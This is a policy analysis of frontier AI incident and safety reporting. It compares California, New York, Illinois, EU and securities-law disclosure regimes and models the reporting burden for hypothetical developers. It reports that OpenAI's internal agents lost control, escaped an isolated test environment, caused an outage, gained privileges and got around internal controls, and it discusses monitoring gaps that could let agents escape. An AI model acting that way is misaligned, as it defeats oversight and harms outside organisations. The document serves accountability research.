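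Neither of the two claims is brought under SB 53, and the opening paragraphs of the complaint do not mention it. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice. Some of the allegations would fit SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies, and SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks. He also accuses it of making misleading statements, which SB 53 forbids about catastrophic risk. The older laws may be easier to use because the state need not show how much compute a model took to train or that anyone faced a catastrophe.

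That choice lowers the possible fines, because the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two OpenAI entities named, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted misled customers instead. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order about how it tests models would probably matter more than either sum.

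The complaint also shows how little a state can learn by asking afterwards. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and declined to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Fifteen states had made a similar demand, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A standing duty to file an incident log would have given these offices a starting point without a lawsuit.

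OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the reports the company has published and its stronger safeguards, and said the suit singled OpenAI out over a problem that every major lab has found (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Four days earlier, on November 12, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in one suit. The groups are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites only that law in its caption and does not mention SB 53 in its opening pages. The groups are asking for an injunction on the ground that the companies cannot reliably control the systems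 they are building. If the groups tried to use a violation of SB 53 as the unlawful practice, the companies would presumably answer that only the Attorney General can sue for fines under SB 53.

### Proposals for reporting on internal models

Before July, Kwon and Casper (2026) had argued that policymakers cannot judge the risks of internal models because developers hold nearly all the information. They also pointed out that a company can keep retraining and reconnecting an internal system, whereas a product has a launch date. A one-off document is therefore poorly suited to internal systems.

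Jacob Charnock and three colleagues set out in April 2026 what developers should report. Their paper, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, sorts the information into four categories. They list several questions under each, but they would start with one from every category, chosen to be useful without costing companies much:

- **Capabilities:** how far the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones.
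- **Usage:** what share of changes to the training process for frontier models a human expert reviews, and how.
- **Safety mitigations:** what safeguards the company has on its internal models.
- **Governance:** which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them.

OpenAI would have struggled to answer the last question in late May, when a team saw worrying behaviour but the people who later had to respond did not hear about it.

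Charnock and colleagues would put the answers in a separate periodic report, which they prefer to a section in each system card. The report would need a new reporting routine, but it would fit with the quarterly summaries that state law already requires, which a developer could publish in redacted form. The most sensitive details would go only to regulators and trusted outside experts.

They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer significantly changes how it uses internal models. The fixed interval is easy to enforce, but a fast-moving event can begin and end between reports. If OpenAI had reported on May 1, its next regular report would have been due on July 30, after the attack was over. An earlier report would have depended on OpenAI deciding that something significant had changed.

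Delaney and colleagues (2026) offer a firmer test for that decision. A developer would update its report whenever something invalidated its published safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The length of the update would depend on how much the risk had grown, so a quiet quarter might need little more than a statement that the old argument still held. Charnock and colleagues, who discuss this test with approval, add that companies should report new uses on sensitive tasks even where the old safety case covers them.

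Suppose OpenAI's safety case had relied on its test environment being isolated. That argument would have failed on May 26, when an agent reached the internet. By July 5 at the latest, the security team knew that agents had caused an outage and had a way to gain greater privileges. The rule proposed by Delaney and colleagues would have required the company to rewrite its safety case at that point, and the company might have asked whether to resume testing before doing so. Most of the benefit would come from the company having to ask that question, even if nobody outside read the answer. But the rule works only if someone who notices that a safeguard has failed also knows that the safety case depends on that safeguard.

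Charnock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their scheme. A developer could understate its risks, and outsiders without access to its systems would struggle to detect this. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can be held against them later. Bonta's suit, which relies partly on OpenAI's past assurances, somewhat supports that argument, though it came after the harm. Companies might also avoid examining their own practices closely if they had to publish what they found, and staff might rush the reports if significant changes were too frequent.

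They did not estimate the time and staff required. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models, and they expect later reports to take little work for developers that already write system cards.

The scheme's definition of internally deployed models is a further difficulty. It covers models doing privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. This sensibly includes models that are also on sale, but a prototype that is only being tested does no such work. If OpenAI used Internal Model 1 only for testing, the scheme might not have covered it.

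In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for serious incidents, Chen reports. It defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack but not the attack on OpenAI's own cluster, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around internal controls. Legislators would have to add a requirement to report what the monitoring finds, since a duty to monitor does not include one.

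In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, two House members introduced Congress's first response, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. According to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, the bill covers only companies that make the technology available to third parties. On a strict reading, that could exclude the unreleased model that prompted the bill.

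METR has asked companies to log every incident in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions. Its earlier assessment of four companies collected 44 such incidents. It has also asked companies to let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* adds that the researchers would be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Outside investigators with that access could check a developer's claims, which Charnock and colleagues say a written report does not allow.

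California has begun regulating the auditors who might do such checking, without requiring anyone to hire them. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, one of which creates a voluntary state credential. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit can reduce a company's legal liability for harm. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered faster implementation and raised the possibility of placing verifiers on site at frontier companies, where they could examine models still being tested.

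## How US securities law joined company reports to offering documents

US lawmakers faced a version of this choice decades before the first system card. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus for buyers, each time it offers shares or bonds to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires companies that are large enough, or that have already sold securities to the public, to keep reporting whether or not they are selling securities. They file an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and reports on important events (Form 8-K).

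The two systems operated separately for about thirty years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which administers both acts, then took about fifteen years to join them. Ball and Ramakrishnan drew on finance to argue that the law should regulate companies, but the SEC's work on these two acts is a better guide to how the documents should fit together.

### Two accounts of the same company

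Each time a company sold securities, its executives, lawyers and bankers wrote a long prospectus, even if its annual report had just described the same business, as Greene (1981) explains in *Integration of the Securities Act and the Exchange Act*. Greene then headed the SEC division that handled company filings. The documents also had different requirements, so a company might need three years of income statements for one type of registration, five for another and two for its annual report.

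Milton Cohen, a lawyer who had led a large SEC study of the markets, proposed a solution in a 1966 article. Brown (2025) reconstructs the argument in *Revisiting (Again) "Truth in Securities Revisited"*. A prospectus goes out of date soon after the offering, but investors keep trading the shares. Yet the SEC put most of its effort into the prospectus. Its staff reviewed registration statements with "remarkable zeal and efficiency" and could block an offering, while periodic reports got less attention and were harder to read and obtain.

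Cohen blamed the order in which Congress had passed the two laws. If it had passed them in reverse, or as one, Cohen argued, it would have started with continuous reports from companies whose shares trade, and then asked what more an offering required. Cohen wanted to trim some "unneeded fat" from the prospectus, but mainly wanted to make periodic reports as good as a current prospectus, so that offering documents could cite them.

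The SEC largely followed that order. It required quarterly reports from 1970 and extended reporting to more industries. In 1980 it adopted a common package of information for annual reports and registration statements: audited accounts, five years of selected financial data, management's discussion of the results, and facts about trading in the shares. Greene points out that the SEC began with the annual report and then turned to the registration forms.

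### The short prospectus

The SEC's *Adoption of Integrated Disclosure System* (1982) introduced the new forms in March of that year and sorted companies into three groups. All three groups had to disclose the same information, but they could put it in different places.

| Form | Who could use it in 1982 | Where buyers found information about the company |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Any company, including those that had filed periodic reports for less than three years | In full in the prospectus |
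| S-2 | Companies with three years of reports | In a shortened account, or in an annual report delivered with the prospectus |
| S-3 | Companies with three years of reports and a wide following in the market | In the periodic reports, which the prospectus cited |

Form S-3 relied on incorporation by reference, which makes an earlier filing legally part of a new one. The prospectus described the offering, including the securities and the plan for selling them. It covered the company only where the periodic reports did not reflect a material change. Greene expected a prospectus under an earlier draft of the form to be ten or twelve pages long.

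The SEC justified this with the theory that markets are efficient. Analysts read the periodic reports of widely followed companies, and the share price reflects what they learn, so repeating the information to buyers would add little. The SEC used a company's float, the value of its shares held by outsiders, to measure how widely it was followed. To use the form, a company needed a float of $150 million, or $100 million if at least 3 million of its shares changed hands each year. Companies of any size could use the form for highly rated bonds, because buyers generally chose those by interest rate and credit rating.

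The SEC also allowed shelf registration, at first under a temporary rule. This lets a company register securities once and sell them later, when it needs money or the market is favourable. Mondaq's *Registered Offering Reform* (2026) explains that under today's Form S-3, the company's later annual, quarterly and event reports automatically become part of the registration statement, so it does not have to amend the statement and stop selling while it waits for approval. Registration takes effect immediately for the largest companies, those with floats of at least $700 million.

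Full use of the form now requires a float of only $75 million, a year of reporting, and, with some exceptions, reports filed on time. In May 2026 the SEC proposed dropping the float and one-year requirements, which would let a company file a shelf registration immediately after its first public offering, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Registered Offering Reform* (2026).

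The rationale for the proposal is that size and reporting history were stand-ins for whether information had reached investors, which mattered when filings existed only on paper. *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports the SEC's estimates that about 1,127 more companies would qualify for the short form and that each would save $388,106 per filing by switching from the long form. A filing that anyone can download may still have few careful readers, and the article predicts debate over whether easy access is the right test.

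Some reformers wanted to go further and have companies register once instead of registering each offering. In the 1990s, an advisory committee urged the SEC to adopt this "company registration" and noted that the Commission had endorsed the idea in 1980 and 1982. The SEC never adopted it in full, and American law has kept a document for each offering even with strong company reports as the base.

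### Who answers for the cited text

The two acts set different standards of liability for errors. Section 11 of the 1933 act imposed strict liability for a false registration statement, so investors could recover without proving that the company had been careless or dishonest. For a periodic report, Brown explains, they had to prove that they had relied on the statement and that the fault was worse than negligence. Cohen thought this was probably one reason companies took the prospectus more seriously.

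Incorporation by reference closed much of that gap. Greene writes that once a prospectus cites an annual report, the company, its directors and the underwriters (the banks that sell the offering) are as responsible for the cited text as if it were printed in the prospectus. A company that expects to sell securities therefore has reason to write its annual report as carefully as a prospectus.

This was awkward for the underwriters, who could be liable for reports they had not seen before the company filed them. Greene still listed their role as an open question in 1981. The SEC partly answered it in 1982 with Rule 176, which lists circumstances that bear on whether an investigation was reasonable. Under Rule 412, if a later filing replaces a statement in a cited report, the old statement is no longer part of the prospectus.

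### The same structure for AI safety

A legislature could structure an AI safety record the same way. Most of the parts exist in some form, but developers send them to different readers and without a common set of definitions.

| Securities filing | Counterpart in an AI safety record | Nearest existing document |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | A full account of all the developer's models, including internal ones, with its safeguards, governance and remaining risks on a stated date | Anthropic's risk report |
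| Quarterly report | New models, new test results and changes since the last report | The summaries of internal-use risk that go to state agencies |
| Event report | Notice within days of a listed event, such as the removal of a major safeguard or a loss of control | State incident reports, which cover a narrower set of events |
| Short prospectus | A short system card for one release | The system card |

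Suppose that Elm, a hypothetical developer, publishes its annual report on February 1, 2028. The report explains how Elm monitors its models, protects their weights and decides whether a risk is acceptable. A quarterly update on May 1 adds a new model that only Elm's engineers use. On June 12 Elm releases that model with a short card, which cites the February report for the company's monitoring and security and the May update for the early tests. The card would still have to contain:

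- the exact model and version, and how it differs from models already in the record;
- test results for that version, with the conditions of each test, such as how much compute the evaluators allowed;
- the safeguards on this product, its permitted uses, and whether customers can download the weights;
- anything material that has changed since May 1;
- the date and section of every filing it cites.

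On Monday, August 21, Elm finds that a filter described in the February report has been off for a month. If Form 8-K's deadline of four business days applied, Elm's event report would be due by Friday, August 25. As with a shelf registration, the report would automatically become part of the June card, so Elm would not have to rewrite the card. A customer who read the card in September would find the correction, provided the card linked to a current list of Elm's filings.

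This would improve on the current arrangement, in which a card goes out of date unless the developer chooses to correct it. The EU's Code already requires companies to update their model reports and lets them cite what they have sent the AI Office, but customers never see most of that material.

If Elm cited the February report on June 12, it would also be repeating the report's contents as of that day. Before every release, it would have to check that each passage it relied on was still true. For example, it would have to check whether the filter was running, which nobody may have had a reason to do since February.

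A counterpart to Rule 412 would help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI explained a rule in its framework through a release document. Readers would know that the later text was current. The state would still have to decide whether OpenAI had changed its framework without following the required procedure.

The short card should probably be a privilege, as the short prospectus is. A developer releasing its first frontier model would write a full card. It could switch to the short card after, say, a year of complete reports filed on time. If it then filed a report late, it would have to write a full card for its next release. Because AI developers have no equivalent of a market following, the law could also require an outside verifier to have examined the record. This requirement would be somewhat like the credit rating that once let small companies use Form S-3 for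 bonds.

A short model card could leave out less than a short prospectus does. Investors who buy new shares are buying a stake in the company, so the annual report describes most of what they are getting. A report on the developer describes only part of what a hospital gets when it adopts a model, because the hospital is buying a product. The test results would have to stay in the card, but the general account of security, monitoring and the framework could move to the developer's report, along with much of the argument about misalignment, as in Anthropic's September card.

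Confidentiality further limits the savings. A public card can usefully cite only what its readers can see, and developers now send their internal-use summaries to state agencies in confidence. The record would need a public version containing everything the cards rely on, or each card would have to include the missing facts.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The SEC could merge its systems for company reports and offering documents because both used the same accounts, in dollars and under largely shared accounting rules. AI developers have no common unit for catastrophic risk. Anthropic rates its risks in words such as "very low" and "low", and readers have no way to compare those ratings with the risks at OpenAI or Google. A legislature could require standard tests, but test scores would not directly measure risk.

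Under the 1982 system, the SEC let managers judge what was material to their own company and tailor their reports accordingly, with no duty to treat identical transactions the same way. Brown argues that investors who hold shares in many companies need comparable information, and that the system has never supplied enough of it. AI disclosure would have a worse version of this problem from the start if each company reported under its own framework.

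AI safety disclosures also have no equivalent of audited accounts. A financial auditor checks figures against detailed standards that apply to every company, whereas the Illinois audit will check whether a developer follows rules it wrote itself. The FRONTIER Act would have a verifier judge whether precautions are adequate, but verifiers have no settled method for testing a claim that a model could not help somebody build a weapon.

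The largest difference is who has a reason to read the disclosures. Analysts study company filings because their clients can lose money, and the case for the short prospectus depended on their work. The victims of an AI catastrophe might own no shares in the developer and buy none of its products. Customers care whether a model works and keeps their data safe, but they have little reason to pay for a check on whether its developer could lose control of an unreleased one. METR and a few bloggers do some of this reading now, and METR depends on the companies for much of its access. Unless a regulator examines the company record, a card may cite a document that nobody has checked.

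### Proposals to use the SEC's own filings

Proposals to apply the securities model to AI mostly call for companies to disclose more in existing filings, rather than for an integrated safety record.

Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a brief for the Social Science Research Council, model their plan on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule. That rule requires a company to report a material cyber incident within four business days and to describe its management of cyber risk every year. For AI they propose:

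- SEC guidance on which AI incidents and risks are material;
- a dedicated item for AI incidents on Form 8-K;
- a standing section in the annual report on AI strategy, governance, risks and dependence on suppliers, with machine-readable labels;
- continued prosecution of misleading claims about AI;
- tighter rules on staying private, since companies can now have up to 2,000 shareholders of record before they must report and can count an investment vehicle as one.

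Under the proposal, a company would file an incident report when an event affected its operations, customers, compliance or finances. A change to a model would not be enough on its own. To show the need for such reports, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related event reports that public companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. About two-thirds had a positive tone, most concerned commercial deals or financial results, and safety rarely came up. Companies often filed under a voluntary catch-all category, which suggests that they did not know where AI events belonged.

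This plan would cover little of the risk that frontier safety laws address. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argue in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that runaway superintelligence has no place in corporate filings, and that the risks worth disclosing come from competition for profit. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might be reportable, because lawsuits and lost customers matter to investors. A loss of control during testing that harmed no one outside the company probably would not be.

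Moini asks for less in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*. Large private AI companies would have to file the ordinary annual and quarterly reports, but would not have to list their shares. The proposal would add triggers such as valuation or revenue to the existing reporting trigger, which is based on the number of shareholders. Moini describes this as a way to put audited finances, material contracts and governance on the public record, and calls securities law "the wrong tool" for AI safety.

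Both plans would still help regulators apply spending or revenue thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act, because large private developers would have to publish audited accounts.

The SEC is now moving to reduce reporting requirements. In May 2026 it proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report (National Law Review, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). It also proposed exempting more companies from having auditors attest to their financial controls, and announced that it was rescinding its climate disclosure rules (Mondaq, *The SEC's Three-Part Proposal In Support Of Capital Formation*, 2026). Strauss and colleagues argue that if quarterly reports are dropped, companies should have to file stronger event reports in return.

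### What companies write about AI risk now

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 American annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. They read the relevant sentences from 50 companies and found much of the wording vague or hypothetical. Large technology companies tended to attribute harm to misuse by others and seldom to their own role in building the systems.

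No company in that sample disclosed a risk from dangerous AI capabilities, even though the sample included Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, which both develop frontier models. The law requires these companies to disclose what could hurt investors, and they disclosed risks of that kind. Fear of liability may also have kept them from admitting technical weaknesses.

British reports show a similar pattern. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 reports by listed companies. In 2025, 41.2% mentioned AI risk, but only 4.3% did so substantively, describing a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Most of the others only named an area of risk. Only four of the 9,821 reports described harm that AI had caused. The classifications are approximate, and most of these companies use AI without developing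 it, so they may have less to disclose than frontier developers.

Jaworski and Sutton offer several explanations for vague disclosure, including immature risk management, a wish to show regulators that the company is aware of the issue, and fear that specific statements will bring lawsuits or scare investors. If companies are vague mainly because they fear lawsuits, applying the prospectus's heavier liability to AI safety records could make them more careful but less informative.

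The SEC's approach to cybersecurity reporting offers a partial remedy. Companies wrote more about cyber risk after the SEC issued general guidance, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether the quality of reporting improved. In 2023 the SEC required companies to report specific items, and Strauss and colleagues think incident reports have since become more timely and easier to compare. An AI law could likewise list the facts each report must contain, such as which safeguards were switched off during the period and for how long. A developer could then be liable for omitting a fact as well as for misstating it.

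## Reporting burden and enforcement compared

Most regimes for frontier AI combine a company-level record with a document for each release, in different proportions. The table compares them with two voluntary schemes and US securities law.

| Regime | Unit of reporting | Timing | Reader | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (in force) | Company framework and internal-use summaries; one report per release | Yearly, quarterly and at release; incidents in 15 days | Public; a state office for summaries and incidents | None required | $1 million per violation |
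| New York (from 2027) | The same, plus an ownership filing | The same, but incidents in 72 hours; ownership filing every two years | Public; a state office | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois (from 2027, partly 2028) | The same as New York | The same as New York, but ownership filing every year | Public; a state agency and the Attorney General | Yearly independent audit | The same as New York |
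| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | One report per model; company framework | Before sale, after material changes, and every six months for leading models | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Company framework, summaries and assessments; one report per release | At release, quarterly, yearly, and at least every six months for assessments | Public and the Commerce Department | Yearly audit; a licensed verifier for the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day; more for disobeying emergency orders |
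| Anthropic's policy (voluntary) | All its leading models together | Every three to six months | Public, with redactions | Required only in narrow cases | None |
| METR's pilot (voluntary) | Internal agents at four companies | Once, in early 2026 | Public; a private report to each company | METR did the assessment | None |
| US securities law | The company; a short document per offering | Yearly, quarterly, after important events and at each offering | Public | Audited accounts | Investors can sue over false statements |

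California caps penalties at a flat sum for each violation, the EU's cap rises with the company's turnover, and the FRONTIER Act's cap would rise with each day that a violation continued. New York's two maximums are also flat sums, and both were ten times as high before the 2026 amendment, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois legislators also considered requiring public reports that did not depend on releases. An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, would have made developers publish a risk assessment report at least every 90 days and hire an auditor every year. The act that became law also requires a yearly audit, but developers submit its quarterly summaries to the state confidentially.

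### How often developers release models

The work of per-release reporting depends on how often a company releases models. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, and it replaced one introduced only on October 1, 2026. At that pace, a company would release about thirty models a year.

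Many of these releases are small upgrades. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Neon performed slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task. Google says that Neon keeps Carbon's level of protection against severe misuse. If so, much of a full safety report on Neon would repeat the one on Carbon.

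Earlier in the year, Google released models more slowly and less regularly. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes a run of small, fast models, equivalent to about fourteen a year. The flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google's chief executive had said would arrive in June, had not appeared by early September. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, an analyst's blog post, reports that Google planned to release new models and updates almost every month.

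Twelve releases a year is therefore a moderate assumption for a leading developer. The count includes only releases that need their own report, since one card can cover a family of models, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5.6.

### The hours for twelve releases

Fir, a hypothetical developer, has twelve such releases a year. The hours below are invented for illustration. They cover writing, checking and approving a document, but not running the tests it describes.

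| Document | Assumed hours |
|---|---|
| Full release report | 1,000 |
| Short supplement for one release, citing the company's record | 250 |
| Quarterly company report | 1,500 |
| Event report on a change that cannot wait for the next quarter | 100 |

Under a per-release design, Fir writes twelve full reports, which take 12,000 hours. Under a company-level design, it writes four quarterly reports and, assuming six important changes a year, six event reports, for a total of 6,000 + 600 = 6,600 hours. Under an integrated design, modelled on the short prospectus, Fir keeps the company record and adds a supplement for each release, for a total of 6,600 + (12 × 250) = 9,600 hours.

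The comparison leaves out incident reports because every design would need them. The fourth column of totals covers the case where Fir writes both the company reports and full release reports that repeat them.

| Releases a year | Per-release | Company-level | Integrated | Both in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,000 | 6,600 | 7,600 | 10,600 |
| 7 | 7,000 | 6,600 | 8,350 | 13,600 |
| 9 | 9,000 | 6,600 | 8,850 | 15,600 |
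| 12 | 12,000 | 6,600 | 9,600 | 18,600 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 6,600 | 14,100 | 36,600 |

With *n* releases a year, the per-release design takes 1,000*n* hours and the integrated design takes 6,600 + 250*n*. The two are equal when *n* is 6,600 / 750, or 8.8, so the integrated design takes fewer hours than the per-release design from nine releases a year. The company-level design does so from seven. A developer that releases four models a year would do the least work under the per-release design, writing four full cards.

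The company-level total stays flat only if releases create no extra work. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require notice of any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability, and some releases would qualify. If all twelve releases qualified and each needed a separate event report, the total would rise to 7,800 hours, still the lowest of the four.

The integrated design is more sensitive to its assumptions, especially the length of the supplement. At twelve releases it saves work only if a supplement takes less than 450 hours, or 45% of the time for a full report. Supplements may take longer than that, because customers need test results for the particular model they use, and those results fill much of a system card. If each supplement took 600 hours, the integrated design would take 13,800 hours in total, more than the per-release design, and would not save work until the seventeenth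 release.

A shorter company record reduces the number of releases needed for the integrated design to take less time than the per-release one. If Fir writes one full company report a year and three quarterly updates of 500 hours each, the record takes 3,600 hours, including event reports. The integrated design then takes fewer hours than the per-release one starting at the fifth release.

Writing both company-level and per-release documents in full creates the greatest reporting burden at every release pace. Anthropic comes somewhat close to this approach, though its system cards and company-wide reports cite each other. State law requires much less, but a legislature that added a public company report to the current duties without allowing shorter release documents would impose the burden shown in the last column.

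### Testing, and what published figures exist

Testing probably takes more work than writing, and including it changes the comparison. Suppose that testing one model takes 3,000 hours, another invented figure. If Fir tests all twelve models under every design, testing adds 36,000 hours to each total. The per-release design then takes 48,000 hours and the integrated design takes 45,600, only 5% less.

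The company-level design could save far more time, but only if companies tested less. If Fir tested only its most capable model each quarter, it would spend 12,000 hours on tests and 6,600 on reports, well under half of the per-release total. Those tests might be enough to judge the company's overall risk, but customers using the other eight models would have no test results for them.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* addresses the same trade-off for models that developers use internally. It proposes reporting scores on public tests of AI research ability, but acknowledges that the longer tests are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing infrastructure. It says regular scores should still be manageable because developers already run these tests for major releases. A company that stopped writing release documents might also stop running the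 tests for releases, and would then have to run them solely for the periodic report.

The SEC's estimate that the short securities form saves a company $388,106 per filing is a rough check on Fir's hours. At an assumed $400 an hour, Fir's savings of 750 hours per release would be worth $300,000. The two figures are close enough to suggest the example is not absurd, but they don't confirm the hours because a prospectus and a system card involve different work.

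The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires the state agency to estimate its administrative costs each year and charge large developers their shares. This will eventually give Illinois an official cost figure, but it will cover the agency's staff and systems, not the developers' own work.

### The burden on readers

Reporting also burdens Fir's readers. Twelve 200-page cards a year would total 2,400 pages, while four company reports the length of Anthropic's 186-page August report would total 744. The integrated design would total 1,224 pages if it combined those four reports with twelve 40-page supplements.

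An agency that followed five developers like Fir would receive 12,000 pages a year under the per-release design. One person reading twenty pages an hour could finish them in 600 hours, or about a third of a working year, so even the EU's few dozen safety staff could manage the reading. Verifying the claims would take most of the effort, and shorter documents would help with that only if they made the claims easier to find and check.

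A hospital that uses one of Fir's models has the opposite problem. It reads one card under the per-release design, but under the integrated design it reads a supplement and then has to follow the citations into a company report that is mostly about models it does not use. The integrated design saves the developer time but may take more of the customer's, unless the supplement includes every fact the customer needs.

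### Missing release reports

When Fir releases a model without a card, anyone can see that the card is missing. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, relied on this when it reviewed nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to publish assessments of the risks from their models' capabilities. The review therefore gives some idea of what companies report with each release when reporting is voluntary.

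Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how researchers collected 857 releases from 2021 to September 15, 2026. They recorded when each model became public, its licence and whether its weights were available, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. A result counted if it gave a number or a substantive finding about a named model, on subjects such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous abilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model for safety did not count.

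The Indian Express reports what they found:

| Releases | Number | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| With a safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| With that result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With no safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Of the 31 matched results, 22 came out after launch, when customers were already using the model. A duty to publish by the day of release would have changed when results were published as well as how many.

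The 3.6% figure makes Chinese developers' disclosure look worse than it would under a frontier law. The 857 releases include 116 research models, and the researchers did not count a flagship model's result for its smaller versions. Many of the releases would probably fall below any compute threshold and would not require a report. SemiAnalysis also warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because companies name versions and sizes differently and may have run tests without publishing them. The review has no comparable figure for American developers, several of which publish cards for their major models.

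According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous abilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is narrower but matters more for catastrophic risk, and it does not depend on how small variants are counted.

Variants of existing models also make missing release reports harder to detect. The researchers had to decide whether a smaller version of a tested model needed its own result. California leaves that decision to each large developer, so a company could describe a model like Neon as a modest change to an earlier one and publish nothing. An outsider would see the release but could be sure that the law required a report only if the model was clearly new.

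### Company records that go out of date

A count like SemiAnalysis's would be nearly impossible for a company-wide record. Outsiders can see that the record exists and when it was published, but to know that it is wrong, they have to know what has changed inside the company since then.

In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 filings in the Chinese government's registers of generative AI, which developers must join before they offer a model to the public. Officials intended one of the registers to track updates to models, but only a few developers refiled when they updated theirs in 2022 and 2023, so the register looked complete while its entries went out of date. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, share a single entry under the company's name.

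These registers are an imperfect comparison because officials set them up mainly to monitor effects on public opinion and social stability. Still, the record became outdated even though the developers had a legal duty to file. Updates did not trigger any reminder to revise the entry.

A law that requires developers to update their company reports has to specify which changes require an update. Suppose a developer reports in February that its monitoring system covers 98% of its internal agents' activity. By June, engineers have connected new tools and coverage has fallen to 91%. The developer might reasonably consider the drop routine, but it might also allow an agent to escape. If the law requires updates after "material" changes, the developer makes the first judgement about whether the drop qualifies. An agency that disagreed would have to show that coverage fell, that the developer knew,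 and that seven percentage points were material. To show that a new model's system card is missing, the agency needs only to know the release date and check the company's website.

The law could instead set numerical thresholds, such as requiring notice when monitoring coverage falls by five points or when a listed safeguard has been off for 24 hours. Thresholds would make violations much easier to prove, but a company could let coverage fall four points every quarter without telling anyone, and legislators would have to predict which safeguards will matter. A combination seems best, with numerical triggers for a few safeguards that every developer has and a general duty to report anything else material.

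### Comparing one record with another

An outsider can also find a false statement by comparing what a company wrote for two different readers. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) explain how this works in securities cases. They are partners at the law firm Cooley, and their advice is for companies that want to avoid being sued.

The main example is Cruise, the self-driving car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Government reporting rules required the company to describe what had happened, but the full account reached the public only after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued. In March 2025 a federal court compared the company's public statements with the regulatory record, found gaps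 large enough to support a claim of deliberate deception, and let important parts of the case proceed.

The court also held that Cruise's description of its cars as "fully driverless" was too loose to be false, since investors would have taken it to mean only that nobody sat in the driver's seat. The court could test Cruise's claim of "Level 4 autonomy" because an industry standard gives that term a technical definition. A safety law that defined terms such as "monitored" or "tested by an outside party" would similarly let courts test developers' claims.

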